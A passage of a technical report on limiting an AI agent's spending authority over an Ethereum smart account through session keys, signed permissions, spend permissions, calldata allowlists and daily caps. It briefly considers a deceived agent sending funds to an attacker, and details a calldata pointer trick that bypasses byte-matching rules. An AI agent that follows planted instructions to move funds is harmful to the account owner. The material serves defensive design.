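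Huang, Liu and colleagues found a similar share by a different method in *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts*, which covers seven chains, including Ethereum, Base and Arbitrum. They filtered transactions up to 15 July 2025, decompiled the suspect contracts and searched for code that passed on incoming assets. Two authors then reviewed each match. They judged 793 of 2,685 contracts malicious and linked those 793 to 63 per cent of 3.66 million authorization transactions. They counted each transaction as one account upgrade, whereas Li and colleagues found about three valid code delegations per transaction, so the two totals aren't comparable.

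Qi and colleagues studied a smaller sample of about 26,000 addresses and also found that a few groups of contracts linked to crime dominated. Their paper gives a rate of 2 to 3 million code delegations per day, which is hard to believe given that Huang and colleagues' data average about 50,000 transactions per day across all seven chains. All three studies were designed to find malicious contracts, so we can't learn from them how many of the other contracts enforce spending limits.

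### Retiring the old key

An owner could trust the limits in the attached code much more if the original key stopped working. *EIP-5003* (Finlay and Wilson, 2022) proposed deploying code at an existing address in a way that would revoke its key, but that proposal is now withdrawn. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) would let the attached code disable the key by running a new instruction, `SETSELFDELEGATE`, which changes the pointer's marker from `0xef0100` to `0xef0101`. The network would still run the account's code, but would reject transactions and authorization tuples signed by the original key. The code could later switch the account to another contract, but nothing could restore the key.

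The first version of *EIP-7851* (December 2024) let owners turn the key off and on again. In the forum discussion, some participants worried that owners would stop protecting a key they had turned off. Others wanted a defence against quantum computers, which might one day calculate a private key from signatures already on the chain. Reactivation would defeat that defence, since an attacker could calculate the key and turn it back on. Guo removed reactivation in early 2026 and added a seven-day delay during which anyone with the key could cancel its deactivation. The delay protected owners from accidents, but it also let a thief cancel.

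The delay was later dropped too. A participant in the later *EIP-7851* discussion pointed out that owners can already try the attached code for seven days or seven months before retiring the original key. Dropping the delay also means the network doesn't have to store a deadline for each account. The next version still required the original key's signature to retire that key. The current version lets the account's code authorize the change instead, because the owner may already have lost or deliberately destroyed the key.

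Permanently retiring the original key is risky because that key can no longer rescue the money if the code has a bug or the owner loses the keys the code accepts. Guo and Consigny want wallets to treat the new instruction as the highest privilege in the account, so an agent's session key must never be able to use it. Retirement makes sense for an owner with well-tested code and a working recovery method, but it is too risky for someone trying out a new contract.

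A retired key could also still sign permits, because some token contracts check signatures themselves. *EIP-8151* (2026) would change `ecRecover`, Ethereum's built-in function for identifying who signed a message, so that it no longer returns the address of a retired key. That could break other systems. Some layer-2 networks rerun `ecRecover` on Ethereum to settle disputes, and an attacker could retire a key between the two runs to make a correct result look false. In a shared wallet that needs three of four signatures, a thief with two keys could retire both and lock everyone out. A participant in the *EIP-8151* discussion noted that the change would also break a wallet that required both the old key and a quantum-resistant one during a transition.

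Ethereum's developers have declined EIP-7851 for the Hegotá upgrade, according to *EIP-8081*, the upgrade's list of proposals (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025). The Ethereum Foundation had recommended declining it in September because it preferred frame transactions. In *Hegotá is for Hardness*, the team behind Geth, one of the main Ethereum node programs, favours another instruction, `SETCODEFROM`.

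*EIP-8298* (Guo, Adams and colleagues, 2026) proposes `SETCODEFROM`, which would give an account the regular code of an existing contract in place of a pointer. Ethereum already rejects ordinary transactions from addresses with regular code, and EIP-7702 rejects authorization tuples from them, so the original key could no longer authorize either. This change is also irreversible, and an owner who installs code without setting up another key could lose the account. A rival draft, *EIP-8164* (Markou and Prestwich, 2026), would permanently replace the old key with one of another signature type. It uses the same `0xef0101` marker as EIP-7851, so Ethereum could not adopt both EIP-8164 and EIP-7851 as written.

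Developers are considering EIP-8298 and EIP-8151 for Hegotá but have not committed to either. The proposals' chances may have improved on 4 December, when developers refocused the upgrade on defences against quantum computers, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-generated news report. For now, an owner who wants limits that no single key can bypass has to deploy a contract and move the money into it.

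## How a session key or signed permission is granted, used and revoked

An owner who has put 10,000 USDC in a smart account must give the agent some authority over the account and be able to revoke it. Smart Sessions, a module for ERC-7579 accounts, stores the agent's rules on-chain and applies them to every user operation the agent's session key signs. With the MetaMask wallet, the owner can sign a message containing the rules, and the agent presents this signed permission each time it pays. Spend Permissions, from the exchange Coinbase, let the agent withdraw tokens up to an allowance and then pay from its own account.

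| | Smart Sessions | MetaMask signed permission | Spend Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rules are | In the module's storage | In the signed message, which the agent keeps | In a signed message, which the agent registers with a manager contract |
| How the agent pays | It signs a user operation with the session key | It calls a manager contract, which has the owner's account pay | It withdraws tokens through a manager contract, then pays from its own account |
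| When the checks run | In the validation phase | Before and after the call | At the withdrawal |
| Who pays for gas | The owner's account or a paymaster | The agent's account, or a service acting for it | The agent's account, or a service acting for it |
| Who can revoke | The owner | The owner, who can also restore the permission | The owner or the agent, permanently |

### Smart Sessions: rules stored on the chain

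A session combines one signature validator, which confirms that the session key signed the request, with a set of policies. As filmakarov (2024) explains on the project's *Smart Sessions* wiki page, some policies, such as an expiry date or a limit on total gas, apply to every user operation. Others apply only to one action, meaning one function of one contract. For the data-buying agent, the action is `transfer` on the USDC contract.

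If a user operation makes several calls, the module checks each one against the policies for that call's action. In the code reviewed in *Rhinestone* (Holterhus, Blockdev and Farkya, 2024), the module checks a call to a function the owner hasn't listed, such as `approve`, against fallback policies. If the owner hasn't set any fallback policies, the module refuses the call.

Startale, a company that makes account software, documents the grant in these steps:

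1. The owner installs the module with a user operation, once per account.
2. A developer generates a session key and stores its private half where the agent will sign.
3. The owner signs a user operation that registers the key's address and its policies. The module stores them under a permission ID.
4. The agent writes user operations for the owner's account and signs them with the session key.

The permission ID is a hash of the signature validator's address, its settings (here, the session key's address) and an arbitrary number called a salt. With different salts, one key can have several sessions, each with its own rules.

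The owner can also skip the separate registration by signing the session's rules off-chain. The agent attaches this signature to its first user operation. The module verifies the signature, stores the session and then applies its rules to that operation, which saves the gas of a second operation. In Rhinestone's developer kit, the signed data include an expiry time and a nonce, and one signature can cover sessions on several chains.

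Most of the data-buying rules fit this design. A policy on `transfer` can restrict the recipient and cap each payment at 20 USDC, and a time policy can end the session after 30 days. The daily cap is harder to enforce. *Session Policies Overview*, from Biconomy, another account software maker, lists caps on each action, on the total and on the number of uses, but none that resets daily. With only a total cap, the owner would have to allow 3,000 USDC from the start, and a thief could send all of it to approved suppliers on the first day in 150 payments.

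One workaround is to give the same key 30 sessions, each valid for one day with a total cap of 100 USDC. The owner can enable them together, although Biconomy's *Smart Sessions* warns that a large batch may exceed the block gas limit on some chains. To revoke the agent's access early, the owner must remove every unexpired session.

The defaults in developer software can be much looser than these rules. Smart Sessions has a "sudo" policy, which permits calls to a function with any arguments. Biconomy's ready-made actions for `approve`, `transfer` and `transferFrom` use it unless the developer chooses other policies. A developer who adds the `transfer` action without choosing another policy lets the agent transfer the whole balance. Startale's sample code lets the session key call `approve` on a USDC contract with any arguments, so the agent could approve a stranger to withdraw all the account's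 USDC. Startale tells developers who want tighter control to turn this option off and add caps and allowlists.

By default, Biconomy's software adds the maximum fee to the spending limit if the agent pays its fees in the token that the limit covers. An owner who sets a limit of 100 USDC and a maximum fee of 5 USDC gets a limit of 105 USDC.

A session can also let the agent's key sign messages on the account's behalf. Other contracts can check these signatures through ERC-1271, a standard for contract accounts, but filmakarov notes that this check cannot write to storage. A policy therefore can't keep a running total of what the agent has signed. If a token accepts permits (signed spending approvals) from smart accounts, one signed message could let a stranger spend the account's whole balance of that token. The module can restrict which kinds of messages a key can sign, and the data-buying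 agent doesn't need to sign any.

### A signed permission that the agent carries

Ethereum's *ERC-7710*, a draft by McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), standardizes how an agent uses a signed permission, though not how it gets one. The agent has its own account, which can be an ordinary key-controlled one and needs no USDC. To pay a supplier, the agent sends the signed permission and the call it wants to a manager contract. MetaMask's *Delegation* describes what the company's own manager, the Delegation Manager, does next:

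1. It verifies the owner's signature.
2. It runs a first check for each condition in the permission, for example that the payment fits today's allowance.
3. It has the owner's account make the call.
4. It runs a second set of checks on the result.

Each condition is a small contract, which MetaMask calls a caveat enforcer. If any check fails, the whole transaction reverts. The signature covers the chain ID and the manager's address, as MetaMask's *Invalid EOA signature* explains, so nobody can use the permission on another chain.

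These checks run during execution and can read the current time, so a daily cap needs no special method. The agent's account, or a service acting for it, pays for the gas, so a thief with the agent's key can't use inflated fees to take ether from the owner's account, as a thief with a session key could.

The manager calls the owner's account as an executor does, so its payments don't count towards any cap the owner has set in Smart Sessions. Only the conditions in the signed permission limit these payments, unless a hook also covers calls made this way.

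For the data-buying agent, the owner could use MetaMask's template for a periodic token cap. They would enter the USDC contract's address, 100 USDC per period, a period of 86,400 seconds and a start time, then add a condition that ends the permission after 30 days. MetaMask lists neither a recipient nor a per-payment cap among the template's parameters, so with the template alone, the agent could send 100 USDC to a stranger in one payment. The owner would need to add conditions on the call data to restrict which suppliers the agent can pay and the size of each payment. Restricting the call's target would not limit who receives the money, because the target is always the USDC contract.

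A signed permission without conditions gives the agent all the authority the account has. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* warns about this, and also that conditions restrict the call but don't guarantee the account's final state. In MetaMask's *Delegation API reference*, the usual function for creating a permission requires a template, and a developer who wants an empty list of conditions has to set an option named `allowInsecureUnrestrictedDelegation`. This keeps developers from leaving out conditions by accident, but only their own software enforces it. Other software can still ask an owner to sign an unlimited permission, and the Delegation Manager will accept it.

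It is also easy to get the units wrong. In one of MetaMask's examples, the text describes a limit of 10 USDC, but the code sets 10,000 units, which is one cent. That mistake makes the limit too low, but a similar one in the other direction would make it many times too high.

The agent can pass on a narrower version of its authority. For example, it might hire a second agent to collect share prices and sign a permission that lets the second agent spend up to 30 USDC a day for one week. The second agent presents this permission along with the first agent's own, and the manager applies the conditions of both. The first agent can only add conditions, so it can't grant more authority than it has.

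This still lets more people and programs spend the owner's money. A permission can even omit the recipient, so that anyone who obtains it can use it. MetaMask's software lets an agent pass on its authority this way. The owner's caps continue to apply, but a stranger could use up the allowance.

### Asking the owner for permission

An owner can't easily judge a signed permission in its raw form because it isn't human-readable, according to MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*. MetaMask's browser extension doesn't let apps request signatures on these raw permissions, because one without conditions could expose the whole wallet. Instead, an app or agent sends a request that the wallet can display in readable form.

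Ethereum's *ERC-7715*, a draft by Isailovic, Rein and colleagues (2024), defines this request. The request specifies the chain, the agent's account, the type of permission and its amounts, and rules such as an expiry date. It can also specify the owner's account or let the owner choose one. MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* includes an example request for 10 USDC a day for one week. The data-buying agent would request the same type, `erc20-token-periodic`, with 100 USDC per period and a 30-day expiry.

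MetaMask then shows the start time, the amount and the length of each period. Its help page, *Understanding advanced permissions*, also describes "total exposure", the most that the app can take over the life of the permission. For the data-buying agent, that would be 3,000 USDC. The owner can approve or reject the request, or change the limits if the app allows it.

A request can also include a justification, in which the app explains why it wants the money. A dishonest app can write "10 USDC a day" there while asking for 1,000, so the owner should judge the request by its amounts and dates.

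If the owner approves, the wallet returns the permission's terms, the manager contract's address and a string of data called the context, which the agent must present when it pays. The returned terms may differ from the request, so the agent's software should read the response before relying on it. In the standard's own example, probably by mistake, the response has an allowance 65,536 times the requested one and no expiry date, even though the request forbids adjustments. The standard requires wallets to enforce permissions correctly, but owners have to trust that they do.

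The readable request supports fewer kinds of limits than the signed permission behind it. MetaMask's *Supported Advanced Permissions* lists periodic and streaming caps for tokens and ether in version 13.23.0 and later. The documented parameters for these caps don't include a list of allowed suppliers or a limit on each payment. An owner who wants both needs a developer to build the signed permission with MetaMask's toolkit, and won't see the screen that explains a readable request.

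MetaMask made the expiry date optional, according to its *What's new in v1.0.0?*, and a permission without one remains valid until the owner revokes it. A streaming cap, which grows by a set amount every second, has no maximum by default, according to MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference*. At 100 USDC a day, an agent that bought nothing for ten days could then spend 1,000 USDC at once.

Support for ERC-7715 is still patchy. TokenPocket, another wallet, documents the request method but marks Ethereum, Base and Arbitrum as "coming soon".

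### Spend Permissions: the agent withdraws first

In Coinbase's design, the owner signs a short list of fields. Base's *Spend Permissions* defines them, and the data-buying agent's permission would look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `account` | The owner's smart account |
| `spender` | The agent's own account |
| `token` | The USDC contract |
| `allowance` | 100,000,000 (100 USDC) |
| `period` | 86,400 seconds |
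| `start` | 1,796,083,200 (1 December 2026, midnight UTC) |
| `end` | 1,798,675,200 (30 days later) |
| `salt` | Any number |
| `extraData` | Empty |

The agent passes the owner's signature to the manager contract's `approveWithSignature` function, which registers the permission. The owner can also register it directly by having the account call `approve`. Once the permission is registered, the agent calls `spend` with an amount. The manager checks that the caller is the named spender, that the permission is active and that the amount fits within the day's allowance, then moves the USDC from the owner's account to the agent's.

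The form has no field for suppliers and no cap on each payment. The daily cap and the expiry work, but they limit only how much reaches the agent. Once 100 USDC is in the agent's account, the manager contract cannot control where it goes next. If that account is key-controlled, a deceived agent can send all of the money to a stranger.

Money can build up in the agent's account, as it can with a daily top-up by hand. An agent that withdraws 100 USDC a day and spends 20 will hold 800 USDC after ten days, and a thief who steals its key can take all of it.

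An agent can easily withdraw more than it needs by accident. Base's *Use Spend Permissions* describes a helper function that prepares a withdrawal and takes the amount as an optional setting. If the amount is omitted, the agent withdraws everything left in the period's allowance. The agent should instead withdraw the exact price of each purchase. If its account can make several calls in one transaction, it can withdraw the money and pay the supplier together, leaving no balance behind. These precautions depend on the agent's software, so they don't prevent a thief with the agent's key from withdrawing the rest of the allowance.

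To enforce the remaining rules, the owner can make the spender a second smart account under the owner's control. The agent gets a session key to this account, with a policy that allows only the three suppliers and at most 20 USDC per payment. The manager contract limits how much the second account can draw each day. This setup relies on two contracts working as intended, but it provides both the daily cap that Smart Sessions lacks and the supplier list that Spend Permissions lack. The session must also let the agent call `spend`, and the owner has to secure the second account's owner key.

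Each signed permission has its own allowance. The salt, a number included in each permission, lets an owner sign two permissions that are otherwise identical. An owner who mistakenly signs a permission for 100 USDC a day twice, with different salts, lets the agent withdraw 200 USDC a day.

### Taking the authority back

Deleting the agent's key or its copy of a signed permission isn't enough, since a thief may have another copy. The owner has to change what the contracts will accept, and that normally takes a transaction:

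- In Smart Sessions, the owner removes the session by its permission ID. Holterhus and colleagues found that removal left some data behind, which the developers then fixed.
- With MetaMask, the owner's account tells the Delegation Manager to disable the signed permission. Only the account that granted it can do this, and MetaMask lets the same account enable it again later.
- In Spend Permissions, either the owner's account or the spender can revoke, and the revocation is permanent. To restore the arrangement, the owner signs a new permission with a different salt.

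To disable a MetaMask permission, the owner must include its details in the call, as the code in MetaMask's *Disable a delegation* shows. An owner who signed the permission in a developer's tool and kept no copy may struggle to provide them. ERC-7715 helps by defining one method that lists all permissions the owner has not revoked and another that revokes one. In MetaMask, owners can find their permissions under "Dapp connections".

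An agent that has passed its authority on to a second agent can cancel the second agent's permission. Disabling the owner's original permission stops both agents and everyone further down the chain, because each later permission depends on it.

A revocation takes effect only when a block includes it. A thief who watches pending transactions can offer a higher fee to spend the rest of the day's allowance first. Revoking also costs gas, so an account with no ether can't revoke until somebody tops it up or a paymaster covers the fee. A thief who uses up the account's ether on inflated fees therefore also delays the owner's response. A revocation on Ethereum doesn't affect a session or permission on Base.

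Revocation does not reverse completed payments or return USDC that the agent has withdrawn to its own account. Token approvals that the agent has granted also remain in effect, and the owner has to cancel each one separately. MetaMask documents a permission type that lets an app or a second agent revoke token approvals.

When the owner doesn't know which key or permission has leaked, it may be simpler to move the USDC to a new account. After that one transfer, the old keys and permissions can't be used to spend anything unless someone pays into the old account again.

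Even honest agents must handle revocation. Under ERC-7710, apps must not assume that a permission they received earlier still works. The agent's software should simulate each payment before sending it, and ask the owner for a new permission if the simulation fails.

An expiry date ends a permission without a gas fee, even if nobody has noticed that the key was stolen. Startale recommends sessions of minutes to hours for risky tasks and of days for safer ones. If the data-buying agent's permission lasted a week instead of 30 days, an undetected thief could take at most 700 USDC under the daily cap, instead of 3,000. However, the owner would have to sign four more times to cover the month.

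## Allowlists and rules on what a call may contain

Whichever way the owner grants authority, the account's code has to judge each payment from the call itself. The data-buying agent needs a rule for each part of the call:

| Part of the call | Rule | What gets through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The USDC contract only | Calls to any contract, including the account's own settings |
| Function | `transfer` only | `approve`, which lets someone else withdraw tokens later |
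| First argument | One of the three suppliers | Payments to strangers |
| Second argument | At most 20 USDC | One payment of the whole balance |
| Ether | Zero | Ether sent along with the call |

It is tempting to stop after the contract, because "only these addresses" sounds like a list of permitted recipients. But compare the call data of two 20 USDC transfers:

| Bytes | Payment to supplier A | Payment to a stranger |
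|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | `a9059cbb` | `a9059cbb` |
| 4–15 | Zeros | Zeros |
| 16–35 | Supplier A's address | The stranger's address |
| 36–67 | 20,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

Two calls that send the same amount of a token to different recipients differ only in bytes 16 to 35 of the call data, which a list of allowed destinations doesn't cover. In *Clarification on Defender Relayer whitelist*, a user named Marto asked whether the allowlist in a transaction service from the software company OpenZeppelin could restrict who receives a token transfer. The reply was that the list covered only the transaction's destination, and that filtering on call data would need a new type of policy.

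Even a rule labelled "recipient" needs checking, because what counts as the recipient can depend on the type of transaction. It does in *Policy rules conditions and actions*, the manual of Fordefi, a company that makes wallets for institutions.

The functions an agent may call matter as much as the contracts it may call them on. Biconomy warns developers never to give an agent unrestricted use of `approve`, but its own ready-made action for `approve` allows this by default.

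### Matching fixed bytes

The simplest rule language compares part of the call data with bytes the owner has chosen. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists the conditions that an owner can put in a signed permission. To allow payments to supplier A, the owner would combine four of them:

| Condition | Setting |
|---|---|
| `allowedTargets` | The USDC contract |
| `allowedMethods` | `a9059cbb` |
| `allowedCalldata` | From byte 4: twelve zero bytes, then supplier A's address |
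| `valueLte` | 0 |

In *MetaMask DeleGator*, a security review of the contracts behind these permissions, Fisch and Roura (2024) point out that the function code and the recipient are next to each other. A single `allowedCalldata` condition starting at byte 0 could therefore cover both.

Adding suppliers B and C as further `allowedCalldata` conditions would block all payments, because a call must pass every condition in the permission and one recipient address can't match three suppliers' addresses. The owner has to sign a separate permission for each supplier. If each permission has its own cap of 100 USDC a day, the agent can spend 300 USDC a day in total.

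The owner can avoid this by using a second account of their own. The main account grants it a permission with the 100 USDC cap, and the second account signs three onward permissions for the agent, each limited to one supplier's address. All three draw on the same cap because the manager contract also applies the original permission's conditions to each of them. The agent must not control the second account, because the agent could then use the original permission without any supplier restriction.

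Byte matching tests only whether bytes are equal, so it can't directly express "at most 20 USDC". It can approximate that limit by requiring the first 29 bytes of the amount to be zero, which leaves three bytes that can hold at most 16,777,215 units, or about 16.78 USDC. Freeing one more byte raises the maximum to about 4,295 USDC, and the owner can't set a limit between the two. For a limit of exactly 20 USDC, MetaMask has a separate condition, `erc20BalanceChange`, which can check after the call that the account's balance has not fallen by more than a set amount.

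When every payment is identical, as with a fixed subscription, the owner can use `exactExecution` to fix the contract, the ether amount and all the call data, so the condition doesn't need to interpret them.

### Comparing values at an offset

Biconomy's *Universal Action Policy*, which works with Smart Sessions, adds comparisons. Each rule has a position in the call data, a condition, a value to compare with, and optionally a running total. For supplier A, the rules would be:

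| Offset | Condition | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal | Supplier A's address | None |
| 32 | Less than or equal | 20,000,000 | At most 100,000,000 |

Biconomy's example has the same form, with limits of 3 USDC per payment and 100 USDC in total. Biconomy counts offsets from the end of the four-byte function code, so the recipient is at 0, whereas MetaMask counts from the start of the call data, which puts the recipient at 4. A developer who copies an offset from one system to the other will check the wrong bytes.

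The policy has 16 slots for rules and a separate number that sets how many of them apply. If the developer enters 1 instead of 2, the policy doesn't check the amount rule, and the agent can transfer any sum to supplier A. Entering 3 is less dangerous, because the blank third rule in Biconomy's example requires the recipient to be the zero address, so the policy would reject every payment. The example also sets the ether limit to the largest possible number. This is harmless with USDC's `transfer`, which doesn't accept ether, but a developer who reuses the code for a function that does has no ether limit.

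The source code of Biconomy's *ABI Session Validation Module*, an earlier module in the same style, defines six conditions: equal, not equal, greater than, greater than or equal, less than, and less than or equal. A call must pass every rule here too, and there is no "or", so three suppliers again need three sessions, each with its own total. An owner who creates a new session for each day to get a daily cap would need 90 sessions instead of 30, and would have to divide the 100 USDC among the suppliers in advance.

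These rules are easy to get wrong. In one of Biconomy's samples, a rule is commented "10 USDC per tx" but requires a value near the start of the arguments for a swap on Uniswap, an exchange, to equal exactly 10,000,000. The swap function takes a group of values, called a struct, in which the amount comes later, so the rule would block ordinary swaps instead of capping them. Biconomy's *Universal Action* warns that positions inside structs are harder to find, and recommends printing the encoded call and testing on a trial network.

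Other systems identify arguments by name instead of position. *Policy Rules*, from Vultisig, another wallet maker, includes a sample USDC rule that lists the allowed addresses for the `to` argument. An owner could put all three suppliers' addresses in that one list.

### Condition trees

Zodiac Roles, a module from the developer Gnosis Guild, can express the whole supplier rule at once. It works with smart accounts such as Safe, which companies and other organizations often use to hold shared funds. Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* describes rules as trees, in which each node defines how to decode a piece of the call data and what test to apply. For the `transfer` function of the USDC contract, the owner could write:

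```
Matches (decode the arguments)
├── recipient: Or
│   ├── EqualTo supplier A
│   ├── EqualTo supplier B
│   └── EqualTo supplier C
└── amount: And
    ├── LessThan 20,000,001
    └── WithinAllowance "data purchases"
```

The extra unit is needed because the language has "less than" but not "less than or equal". All three suppliers share one allowance, which the module reduces only after a payment succeeds.

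The same tools can restrict more complicated calls. Gnosis Guild's example permits swaps between the tokens WETH and DAI through one pool on the exchange Balancer, and requires both the sender and the recipient to be the account itself. Without the recipient condition, whoever used the permission could swap the account's tokens and send the proceeds to their own address. Another operator, `WithinRatio`, compares two values from the call and can be used, for example, to refuse a swap at a poor rate.

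An owner can also add a custom test as a separate contract, but the test must not keep a running record, because the payment may still fail after the test runs. The tree must describe the type of every field, even unrestricted ones, or the module would decode the rest wrongly.

### When a rule and a contract read the same bytes differently

A rule protects money only if it checks the value that the receiving contract will use. This is simple for `transfer`, because both arguments have a fixed length and position. Text, lists and raw bytes vary in length, so the argument's position in the call data holds a pointer to where the content begins.

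Suppose a payment contract has a function `payAll(address[] recipients)`, which pays a fixed fee to every address in a list. The owner adds a byte rule that requires supplier A's address at bytes 64 to 95 after the function code, where it normally is. An attacker can satisfy the rule and still redirect the money:

| Bytes after the function code | Normal call | Attacker's call |
|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 32, where the list begins | 96 |
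| 32–63 | 1, the number of recipients | 1 |
| 64–95 | Supplier A | Supplier A |
| 96–127 | | 1 |
| 128–159 | | The attacker |

The contract follows the pointer to byte 96 and pays the attacker. Supplier A's address is still at the position the rule checks, but the contract never uses it. Fisch and Roura found this weakness in `allowedCalldata` and warned that an attacker could completely bypass such a restriction. They advised using it only for fixed-length arguments.

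The owner can close the gap by also fixing the pointer and the length of the list, although Fisch and Roura call this tedious and error-prone. MetaMask's sample code for the condition includes the text "Hello Gator" and is safe because the fixed bytes start at byte 4 and include the pointer. Biconomy's scheme requires a separate rule for the pointer, the length and each 32-byte piece of the content.

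A checker can instead follow the pointer, as the receiving contract does. Zodiac Roles does this, and Biconomy's earlier module does it for the outer layer of a payment, where the USDC call is a variable-length argument of the account's `execute` function. But following the pointer doesn't establish how long the data should be. The security firm Zellic reported in *Add length validation for calldata in validateSessionUserOp* that a Biconomy module read the recipient from bytes 16 to 35 and the amount from bytes 36 to 67 without checking the total length. Biconomy then added a fix.

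Lido's *ERC20Verifier*, a contract from an Ethereum staking project, has a stricter defence. It accepts only `transfer` and `approve`, and checks a call in these steps:

1. It confirms that the call sends no ether and that the call data is exactly 68 bytes long.
2. It looks up whether the token, the caller and the recipient each have the required role.
3. It refuses the zero address as a recipient, and transfers of zero tokens.
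4. It encodes the function, recipient and amount again in the standard way, hashes the result, and compares this with the hash of the original call data.

If someone hides data in the padding before the address, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses the call. The method also works for `payAll`, because the attacker's call decodes to a list with one address, and encoding that list again gives a pointer of 32 instead of the attacker's 96.

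Lido's roles would still be too loose for the data-buying agent. The recipient role covers approvals as well as transfers, and the verifier allows approvals of any amount. Even if the verifier decoded every call correctly, an agent that could pay supplier A could also approve supplier A to withdraw all 10,000 USDC.

A more general remedy is to use one standard format for every action. A contract file for EIP-8354, a proposed Ethereum standard, requires the program that checks an action and the contract that performs it to hash the same fields in the same order. If they read the action differently, the hashes don't match and the check fails.

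### Batches and calls inside calls

One request can contain several calls, and a rule has to cover all of them. Smart Sessions checks each call separately, and Rhinestone's *checkAction* defines each check's inputs as the target, the ether amount and the call data.

In systems that treat the batch as a list, the developer must write that loop into the rule. Turnkey, a service that holds keys and checks policies before signing, has `all` and `any` tests for lists. With `any`, one payment to supplier A would let through a batch that also paid a stranger. Turnkey's rules can also require an exact number of calls. They identify the parts of each call by number, so `call[0]` is the target and `call[1]` is the ether amount. Using a name such as `call['target']` produces an error.

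MetaMask offers conditions that specify every call in a batch. One permits exactly two calls, first a chosen call to a chosen contract and then a token transfer with a set recipient and amount.

Nested calls are harder to check because some contracts accept a list of instructions and carry them out in turn, so the function name gives little indication of what the call will do. Fordefi's *Sample Policy Rule with Advanced ABI Check* handles swaps on Uniswap v4 by testing whether the call data contains the addresses of two tokens. Fordefi notes that this matches a swap in either direction, so an owner who wanted the agent only to buy a token would also allow it to sell. Zodiac Roles can decode a call inside another call's arguments, or extract a range of bytes from packed data, but someone has to describe the inner format correctly. Leaving such contracts off the allowlist is safer for an agent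 that only buys data.

None of these checks covers a payment that the agent authorizes with an off-chain signature, because the account makes no call for them to inspect.

### The ENS endowment

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) gives readable names to Ethereum addresses. The asset manager kpk, formerly karpatkey, invests an endowment for ENS token holders. Zodiac Roles blocks any transaction outside a policy the token holders have approved. The manager is a company, not an AI agent, but the case gives an idea of how much upkeep a detailed allowlist needs.

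ENS proposal EP 5.12, *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, replaced the fourth version of the policy with a fifth. By proposal EP 6.38, the requests for changes had reached number eight.

Most of the documented changes followed shifts in the market. EP 5.12 removed swaps on Uniswap v2 because too little money remained in its pools, and dropped old versions of the Compound and Stakewise services as newer ones replaced them. It let the manager sell 16 kinds of token but buy only seven. Another request added new Balancer pools because, according to ENS, money was moving there from the old ones. It also added the lending platform Morpho as a new source of income. The seventh update, ENS's *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, added three lending markets on the Fluid platform and removed a rewards contract. Under a fixed allowlist, the manager would have kept permissions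 for declining services but had none for their replacements.

Review varied from one revision to the next:

- For EP 5.12, two auditing teams, G0 Group and Omniscia, had examined the new module's code. To help people review the policy itself, karpatkey provided a test account with the current permissions and a display of the old and new versions side by side.
- For another proposal, karpatkey hired the monitoring company ThirdGuard. ENS records that this followed requests for an independent review, partly to reduce "delegate fatigue" among the people who vote on behalf of others.
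- The seventh update gave reviewers a link to the exact transactions it would carry out.
- The eighth was to go to a governance call and a review by another firm, Blockful, before the vote, according to coltron.eth, in *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*.

An audit of the module doesn't show that the policy is sensible, and in ThirdGuard's case the company asking for permissions also chose the reviewer. Testing which calls the policy blocks provides useful additional evidence. *Deploy kpk Sub-Roles architecture* reports two simulated calls for a similar arrangement at Balancer. The policy allowed the manager to approve the token wstETH for a lending pool but blocked the same approval for USDC.

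EP 5.12 left the old version of the ENS module active to avoid disruption, so deleting a permission from the new version had no effect on any matching permission in the old one. A later proposal was meant to disable the old version, and the eighth update still listed that step. EP 5.12 also included transactions that set obsolete token approvals to zero.

### Paying sellers the agent has not met

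An allowlist of three named suppliers suits an agent that makes regular purchases, but an agent that searches for the best source of data may want to pay a seller it found a minute ago. The owner of a personal account can add an address with one signature instead of a vote, but has to be available and check the address. A deceived agent can ask the owner to add the attacker's address, so the owner shouldn't rely on the agent's description of the seller.

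Blocking known bad addresses is a weak substitute for an allowlist, because an attacker can create a new address for free. Chainlink's *Policy Library*, a set of ready-made contracts, includes a denylist.

A registry can let the account accept a category of sellers. Chainlink's identity system links a person's or company's addresses and attaches credentials, such as proof of an identity check, that contracts can verify at the time of payment. An owner could permit payments to any seller with a valid credential. This makes sellers easier to trace, but it doesn't show that their data are worth buying, and the agent still can't pay anyone who hasn't enrolled.

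The order of such rules also matters. One of Chainlink's policies approves a payment immediately if all the addresses it checks are on a list, and skips all later policies. If the owner puts this policy before the 20 USDC cap, a listed seller can receive any amount.

Another partial answer is to ask the owner only about unfamiliar sellers. *Configure Policies*, from Fireblocks, a company that safeguards digital assets for institutions, describes rules that can allow a transaction, block it, or require a further approval ("2-TIER"). The owner could allow known suppliers and require approval for everyone else, then add each approved seller to the list. However, the agent has to wait for approval before its first purchase from each new seller, and an owner who receives many requests may stop reading them carefully.

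For very small purchases, the owner could accept some risk instead. In Zodiac Roles, an "or" at the top of the tree could add a second branch that permits payments to anyone, up to 1 USDC each and 5 USDC a day. The allowance for known suppliers would then have to be lowered to 95 USDC a day to keep total spending within 100 USDC. A thief with the agent's key could send at most 5 USDC a day to their own address, or 150 USDC over the 30 days.

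## Per-payment caps, daily caps and the losses they allow

An allowlist restricts who can receive money, but not how much. The data-buying agent may spend 20 USDC per payment and 100 USDC per day, but there are several ways to implement a daily cap. Under the most common one, a thief with the agent's key can take 200 USDC within seconds.

### How each cap counts

In this table, x is the amount of a new payment, t is the current time and t₀ is the time the cap starts. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

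| Cap | A payment passes if | What the contract stores |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | x ≤ c | Only the limit c |
| Lifetime total | S + x ≤ T | S, the total spent so far |
| Number of uses | n + 1 ≤ N | n, the number of uses so far |
| Fixed window of length p | S + x ≤ A, where S returns to 0 whenever k = ⌊(t − t₀)/p⌋ changes | S, and the value of k at the last payment |
| Rolling window of length p | R + x ≤ A, where R is the sum of all payments since t − p | The time and amount of each of those payments |
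| Streaming | S + x ≤ the smaller of I + r(t − t₀) and M | S, the total spent so far |

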